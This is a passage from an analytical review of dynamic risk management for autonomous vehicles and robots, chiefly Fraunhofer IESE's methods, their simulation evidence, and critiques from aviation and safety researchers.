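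The gain disappears when the friction estimate is too uncertain. With an estimated friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, none of the patterns improved on the worst case. Meeting a threshold of one in a million requires a margin of 4.75 standard deviations, which would put the friction at about 1.38, above the assumed maximum of 1.1.

### The follower's own grip

The formula also needs a value for the follower's braking, which Groß and colleagues neither state nor tie to the road surface. They say only that every variable except the leader's friction is either measured perfectly or set to a worst-case estimate.

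The results give an approximate value, since the worst-case distances at both reaction times fit an average braking of about 6.4 metres per second squared. Averaging the follower's braking distance over the four road surfaces, using the weather weights, gives nearly the same figure. The follower's braking may therefore vary with the weather in the simulation, although a fixed value of 6.4 would fit as well.

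A fixed value for the follower's braking would be unsafe, because snow allows at most 4.0 metres per second squared and ice 1.4. Suppose both vehicles are on snow at 20 metres per second, and the selector passes on a friction of 0.65 for the leader. The formula gives a gap of 2.5 metres if the follower's braking is fixed at 6.4, but more than 21 metres if it is set to the 4.0 that snow allows.

If the braking does vary with the weather, the simulation assumes that the follower has an exact value for its own grip. A real vehicle would have to estimate this too, and overestimating it would be the dangerous error. The errors for the two vehicles largely cancel out when both are on the same surface and share one estimate, but not when the leader brakes on a dry patch while the follower is still on ice.

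The saving is 4.3 metres either way, because the follower's terms are the same with and without the friction estimate, but the percentages change. If the follower always had to assume ice, it would need about 150 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and 4.3 metres would be about 3% of the gap.

### Other limits of the simulation

The friction estimates were simulated too. Groß and colleagues justified the normal distribution with the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent influences tends towards that shape. But the theorem is much less accurate for the one-in-a-million errors that matter here than for ordinary errors. If the real standard deviation were 25% larger than the vehicle's estimate, the friction would exceed the chosen value about 70 times as often as the threshold allows. The thresholds were also assumed rather than derived from a safety analysis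 of a real platoon.

Only one variable was uncertain. When several are uncertain, each gets only a share of the acceptable uncertainty, so each needs a wider margin. Fixed shares are wasteful because one variable may not need its share when another slightly exceeds its own. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first, then applying a pattern to the resulting safe distance.

They leave open how errors depend on each other over time. If a model makes ten estimates a second and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerously wrong, independent errors would occur about once every 28 hours, and most would last a tenth of a second. But a dirty lens could cause one error that lasts an hour, making it far more likely that the leader brakes hard while the gap is too short. A threshold for single estimates therefore does not determine how often the vehicle will be in danger.

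### Objections from aviation

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines the four patterns for use in aircraft and is mostly critical. It treats all four as variants of one pattern, "value overriding", and lists requirements that are not obvious from the original paper. Engineers must be able to establish a safe worst-case value independently. The uncertainty estimates must be trustworthy even for inputs unlike the training data, where a model can be wrong while reporting low uncertainty. The adaptive patterns must also identify the situation correctly. This is generally a perception problem too, so assuring perception would require perception that is already assured.

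The first of these requirements is easier to meet for friction, because physics limits how high friction can be. A pedestrian-detection model's worst-case output is that someone is in the way, and a vehicle that often fell back on that output would hardly move.

Fenn and colleagues also object to the principle behind these patterns, which is to reduce safety margins to improve performance. Aircraft must have margins for conditions that nobody could foresee, and small reductions can add up over time until a system operates at a much higher risk than the one approved. They conclude that the patterns in their current form are unlikely to be acceptable for highly critical functions.

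This objection applies to the fixed patterns as well as the adaptive ones. A worst-case friction of 1.1 protects the follower whatever the reason for a bad estimate, while a margin based on test data covers only the kinds of error that occurred in the tests. Groß and colleagues counter that autonomous systems limited to worst-case values would perform unacceptably badly in complex environments.

### Warehouse robots with Hitachi

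Also in 2022, Fraunhofer IESE and Hitachi applied runtime risk assessment to mobile robots that work among people. *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* replaces a worst-case stopping area around each worker with models of the current risk and the robot's capabilities. According to Fraunhofer IESE, the team first analysed how risks and capabilities vary in a warehouse, and from that analysis built models that monitors could use during operation. SINADRA handled the risks, and conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) handled the capabilities. Fraunhofer says the chance that a person will move into a robot's path can depend on the person's current task or on how people have moved at that spot before.

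The team evaluated an example in simulation, and Fraunhofer IESE reports a predicted 20% cut in the robots' movement time when people and robots move in similar directions. These scenarios should give a large gain, because a robot behind a worker who is walking away is unlikely to hit them, but a worst-case rule has to allow for the worker turning round at any moment. When their paths cross, the real risk is closer to the worst case, so there is probably less to gain. If the favourable scenarios made up a quarter of a robot's movement time, and nothing changed in the rest, the overall saving would be 5%. The 20% figure is evidence of efficiency, not of safety.

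Hitachi had obtained a larger figure in 2021 with a different method. Its *Provides new safety functions through a cyber-physical system* describes a central server that gives people and machines separate areas to move in and stops a machine when someone breaks the rules. In simulated passageways with obstructed views, this improved efficiency by about 30% compared with slowing the machines down. Hitachi did that evaluation with another institute, Fraunhofer IKS, and it does not corroborate the 20%.

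In August 2023 Adler said that the group's approach worked "very well" in simple environments like warehouses, and that Hitachi planned to equip its driverless forklifts with it. Hitachi does not seem to have publicly announced that it did so. Hitachi (2024) announced a field test with Fraunhofer IESE in which a self-driving vehicle approached a pedestrian crossing. When pedestrians often ran out in front of the vehicle, the safety function stopped it. As more pedestrians followed the rules, the vehicle switched to a different safety function and stopped less often. A driver and an assistant were on board throughout.

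This went beyond simulation, but Hitachi doesn't report the number of crossings or stops. The vehicle would also have stopped less often simply because fewer people ran in front of it. To isolate the effect of switching, the engineers would have to compare both safety functions under the same pedestrian behaviour.

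## 2023 to 2026: the combined architecture and its reception

By 2023 the group had separate methods for estimating risk, checking what a machine can do and handling uncertain perception. A vehicle needs all of these at once, and they affect each other. Rain, for example, makes pedestrians harder to detect and lengthens the braking distance.

Adler, Reich and Hawkins (2023) set out to organise the field in *Structuring Research Related to Dynamic Risk Management for Autonomous Systems*. Schneider and colleagues cite them when distinguishing external risk factors, such as a cyclist about to turn, from internal ones, such as a failed component or a sensor with limited range. How much an internal fault matters depends on the external situation. A broken rear-facing radar is nearly harmless on an empty road but dangerous when the car is about to change lanes in traffic.

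### A loop that runs during operation

Schneider and colleagues combine the methods in a repeating loop: monitor, analyse, plan and act. The vehicle gathers information from its sensors, internal fault monitors and other machines. It uses DRA and DCA to analyse this information and DRC to plan the best performance that is still safe, then carries out the plan.

The loop runs beside the ordinary driving software, which keeps its own safety rules. DRM adjusts values in those rules that engineers would otherwise fix in advance. The paper's example is RSS, whose safe distances depend on parameters set during development. Human drivers break the RSS rules quite often, so a car that always obeys them may be overly cautious, which might even make it less safe.

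In an invented example, two cars travel at 25 metres per second. The follower takes half a second to react, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 6. If the leader could brake at 8, the RSS formula gives a gap of 30 metres. If DRA detects a clear road ahead of the leader and predicts that it will brake no harder than 6, the gap falls to 17 metres. If DCA instead detects that the follower's brakes can now manage only 5, DRM can lengthen the original 30-metre gap to 41 metres. The paper does not specify which parameters DRM should change.

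### ConSerts and the baler

ConSerts are used for capability assessment when machines from different manufacturers work together. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a round baler, which a tractor pulls along rows of cut crop to press the crop into bales. The baler can control the tractor's speed and steering through an interface called tractor implement management. Industry guidelines define how the interface works, but the baler's manufacturer does not know how safely a particular tractor will respond.

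The example assumes an agreement that the manufacturer of the baling application is responsible for the whole combination. The manufacturer's engineers analyse hazards such as the tractor accelerating or steering when it should not. They deal with causes inside the baler in the usual way, and for causes outside it they specify demands that the other machines must meet during operation.

Each machine's certificate lists several possible guarantees and the demands on which each depends. Machines at the bottom of the hierarchy work out their guarantees first and pass them upwards. A GPS receiver might pass one to the tractor, which uses it to work out a guarantee for its steering and passes that to the baler. The baler's engineers only have to consider the tractor's guarantee, not the receiver behind it. At the top, the baling application uses the guarantees it receives to set a maximum speed,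 as in this invented example:

| Tractor's guarantee against unwanted acceleration | Crop-row scanner's guarantee | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| High integrity | Yes | 15 km/h |
| High integrity | No | 10 km/h |
| Low integrity | Yes or no | 5 km/h |
| None | Yes or no | The driver keeps control |

A manufacturer who had to assume the weakest acceptable tractor would limit every combination to 5 km/h.

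The runtime check uses simple yes-or-no logic, so engineers can develop it to a high integrity level "without too much hassle", according to the paper. But it requires machines to exchange safety information in a common format, and the paper calls the need for such formats and protocols a significant obstacle today.

### When the risk model is wrong

DRA is much harder to certify. A Bayesian network may omit an important influence or contain a wrong probability, and a learned model may fail for reasons nobody can identify. Schneider and colleagues themselves describe two problems as unsolved: finding the relevant risk factors and combining them into a criterion that separates safe from unsafe situations. In the RSS example, if the software wrongly concludes that the leader will not brake hard, the follower drives 13 metres too close.

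They reply that the conventional last layer of defence, not the risk model, is responsible for safety. Ideally, the outer layers work so well that the last layer rarely has to act.

This reply is partly right in the RSS example. If the follower has an emergency brake that achieves 8 metres per second squared, the formula gives a minimum gap of 16 metres, even if the leader also brakes at 8. DRM could therefore safely shorten the gap to 17 metres even if its risk model were wrong. It could not safely go below 16, and engineers would have to prove that the brake achieves 8 on the current road surface.

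A simple last layer is sometimes not enough. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024), a paper from Fraunhofer IESE, describes a car following another at the RSS distance when the car in front swerves around a broken-down truck. With the figures above, if the car in front is 5 metres long and swerves 10 metres before the truck, the following car needs about 52 metres to stop but has only 45.

Wolf's other example is an off-road vehicle climbing a slope. It detects an obstacle and slows down, which makes it lose traction and slide, so it might roll over. An expert driver might choose to hit the obstacle and bring the vehicle to a safe state later. Here the protective mechanism creates the greater danger. Engineers could add a rule for each such case, but Wolf argues that specifications will always be incomplete.

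Perception is another weak point. In the 2024 architecture, it supplies both the driving software and DRM, so if it fails to detect a pedestrian, both may miss the pedestrian. A last layer meant to catch such errors would need its own means of detection. The open challenges Wolf lists include the dependence on uncertain perception and the integration of DRM into existing driving software.

Fraunhofer IKS's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* argues instead that intelligent functions need equally intelligent safety mechanisms. Such mechanisms would help on Wolf's slope, but engineers would then have to certify the intelligent part after all. Schneider and colleagues say it is an open research question whether safety measures for AI-based models can be as effective as those for conventional software. *Taxonomy of Safe Uncertainty Handling in the Context of Dynamic Risk Management* (Schleiß, Zafar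 and colleagues, 2024) classifies DRM schemes by their utility and by how far engineers can assure them, and identifies precise and trustworthy uncertainty estimates as a major factor in improving utility.

### LOPAAS

The largest project to develop these ideas was LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems), which Adler managed. Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonomous systems require a paradigm shift in safety engineering* announced the project in 2021, with 3 million euros in funding over three years. Fraunhofer IESE contributed DRM, and the University of York contributed its experience in building safety arguments. Fraunhofer IKS, IESE's sister institute in Munich, worked on recognising situations with AI and monitoring the uncertainty. The partners wanted to produce a reference architecture with a matching safety argument and then get the results into standards.

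KAN's *Safety in AI systems* describes the general idea of such an architecture, in which measures like managing uncertainty in perception interact to form layers of protection. LOPAAS applied it to private cars with a highway pilot, which takes over the driving on well-mapped motorway sections in simple weather, and to robotaxis or shuttles, which carry passengers without a driver. The partners used highway-pilot scenarios to study their safety concepts. DRM was supposed to let the car anticipate, keep its distance and avoid hard braking.

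In July 2024, *Lopaas* in Driving Vision News reported that the project had developed its architecture. An April 2025 workshop paper, *Enhancing Safety and Performance of Autonomous Systems in Open Contexts*, presented the architecture as a way to improve both safety and performance. The project's announcements describe aims but give no measured change in speed, comfort or collisions for either kind of vehicle. The platooning and warehouse simulations remain the group's main numerical evidence.

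A separate German project took a more conventional approach to driverless motorway trucks. Fraunhofer AISEC's *ATLAS L4 conclusion* describes a prototype with redundant braking and steering, plans for continuing with reduced functions after a fault, and a control centre for technical supervision. The project shows that developers can build a prototype without first working out how to certify a risk model. DRM could still be needed, since a redundant brake does not correct an over-cautious following distance.

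### Are safe self-driving cars slow?

The case for LOPAAS rests partly on the claim, made in Fraunhofer's 2023 announcement, that making self-driving cars safer than human drivers with current technology would make them slower and less comfortable. Fraunhofer attributed this finding to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers. It also said that pilot studies by German carmakers confirm passengers' perception that autonomous vehicles are mostly slow and hesitant, but did not name the studies.

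The insurance institute's study is probably its 2020 analysis of US crashes. That analysis estimated that self-driving cars would prevent only about a third of crashes if they perceived the road better than people and never became incapacitated, but otherwise drove like people. To prevent most of the others, they would have to put safety ahead of passengers' preferences about speed. The estimate was projected from crashes involving human drivers, not measured from how self-driving cars behave. It also supports DRM less than the announcement suggests, because DRM can recover time lost to needless caution, whereas safety justifies the time a car loses by not speeding.

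The evidence that people often break the RSS rules is more relevant, because it suggests that a car strictly following the rules would be more cautious than the surrounding traffic. But a robotaxi company does not have to use fixed worst-case values. If its software already adapts to the situation, DRM adds less than it would in a warehouse with a fixed speed limit.

By February 2026, a commercial robotaxi service had started in central Abu Dhabi and the US company Aurora was expanding its driverless truck operations, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Excessive caution has therefore not kept all such vehicles off the market, but these deployments are not evidence of how often the vehicles hesitate. A proper test would compare their journey times with those of human drivers on the same routes.

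### Workshops and standards

Much of the discussion of DRM has taken place at events that Adler helped to organise. The DREAMS workshops began in 2020 at the European Dependable Computing Conference (EDCC) and focused on how autonomous systems manage risk. Their successor, SafeAutonomy, covers safety assurance more broadly, including virtual testing and human-machine interaction. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *EDCC 2025*, the organisers in 2025 were Adler, Richard Hawkins of York and Philipp Schleiß of Fraunhofer IKS, one from each LOPAAS partner. EDCC's *Technical Programme* for April 2026 lists three workshops, including a new one on AI safety and security, but SafeAutonomy is not among them.

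Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, gave a keynote at the 2020 workshop. He proposed a safety case supported by safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the case's claims still hold. The workshop's organisers at Fraunhofer IESE interpret the "runtime safety monitor" on one of his slides as related to DRM.

The placement is sensible, and it gives DRM a limited role. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that cars will brake hard no more than once per 1,000 kilometres, but the fleet does so three times as often. A monitor might handle every incident correctly without detecting that the claim is false. To detect that, someone has to compare data from many journeys with the original argument.

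Detlev Richter of TÜV Süd, a German testing company, spoke at the same workshop in favour of DRM for smart manufacturing. His support matters because testing companies have to judge whether such systems are safe. He and Adler also belonged to a working group on AI in manufacturing, which agreed that DRM was needed and drafted a recommendation for Germany's AI standardization roadmap. This is professional support, but it was not independent of Adler, and a recommendation for further action falls far short of a standard that manufacturers can follow.

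The German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61, on autonomous systems, is more concrete. Schneider and colleagues cite its clause on monitoring a system's normal behaviour in connection with safety supervisors. They also report that the rule refers to digital dependability identities, machine-readable descriptions of a system's safety properties. The group helped develop these identities, so the rule takes up one building block of DRM rather than DRM as a whole.

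Adler has also continued to work on machinery. In 2025 he co-wrote a conference paper with Wolny, Vock and colleagues, *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*. In June 2026 Vock spoke at IWASS, a workshop on the safety of autonomous systems. According to the abstract of the talk, the EU's AI Act and new Machinery Regulation are in force but not yet fully applicable, and authorities are still finalising the framework for safety-critical AI in machines.

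### Use by other researchers

Several applications of DRM come from Fraunhofer's partners. In *Dynamic Risk Management for Safely Automating Connected Driving Maneuvers*, Grobelna, Zacchi and colleagues (2021) studied cars that exchange messages while one overtakes another on a highway. Assuming a fixed worst case for the unreliable wireless link would make the car pass up safe opportunities, so their method calculates during operation how much the link's uncertainty adds to the risk. They report better utility without unacceptable risk, but the result is not independent of Fraunhofer, since they worked at Fraunhofer IKS and Schleiß was one of them.

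The project on shuttle buses in pedestrian zones is not independent either. RRLab, a robotics laboratory in Kaiserslautern, planned to combine its driving software with prediction models from Fraunhofer IESE and evaluate the result in simulation and on a real bus. Wolf, who helped produce the early results from combining the two approaches, calls them promising.

The partner institutions have since continued related work. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture for AI-controlled industrial robots, built for Hitachi. The project shows that Hitachi still works with Fraunhofer on safety, but it is not evidence that Hitachi has put DRM into its forklifts. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) at York published a new version of their guidance on assuring autonomous systems in complex environments.

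Researchers elsewhere have developed similar methods. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025), from the Munich research institute fortiss, describes a Bayesian network built from a hazard analysis and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. During operation, the network uses current environmental conditions to estimate how well a parking system is detecting objects, whereas SINADRA mainly predicts what other road users will do. The similarity suggests that the approach is a natural one, but not that fortiss took it from Adler's group.

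Other evidence of outside interest is weaker. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) cites a paper on runtime monitors led by Fraunhofer IESE as one of several alternatives. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) criticises runtime assurance methods in general for their weak connection to design-time verification. If the two are separate, a monitor may check conditions that the original proof did not rely on, or miss one that it did. Fenn and colleagues examine the group's work much more closely in their mostly critical review of the uncertainty patterns for aircraft.

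### Acceptable risk or fixed constraints

Koopman and William Widen disagree on a more basic point in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They see safety as satisfying constraints, including legal and ethical ones, rather than as optimising risk. In their view, low overall risk would not excuse a vehicle that drove negligently or shifted danger onto pedestrians.

A German textbook chapter, *Grundlagen und Schlüsseltechnologien für autonomes Fahren*, quotes Adler as saying that safety generally means acceptable risk, not that no harm can occur. *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, which shares its title with the keynote at the 2025 workshop, also defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. It adds that risk is partly subjective because the people affected may disagree about what is acceptable.

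Suppose a robotaxi reaches a stop sign at night and its sensors show an empty junction. The estimated risk of rolling through slowly may be far below any reasonable limit, so a controller based only on estimated risk would not stop. A constraint to obey stop signs would make it stop anyway, which would also protect a cyclist without lights whom the sensors had missed.

In practice the two views overlap. Schneider and colleagues want to optimise performance while guaranteeing safety, and they leave rules such as RSS in place. Engineers could also prevent DRM from overriding traffic law. But the RSS distance is a constraint, and DRM would loosen it based on a risk estimate. Developers who accept Koopman and Widen's view would have to decide before release which constraints DRM may adjust, and set limits that it cannot cross however safe the situation appears.
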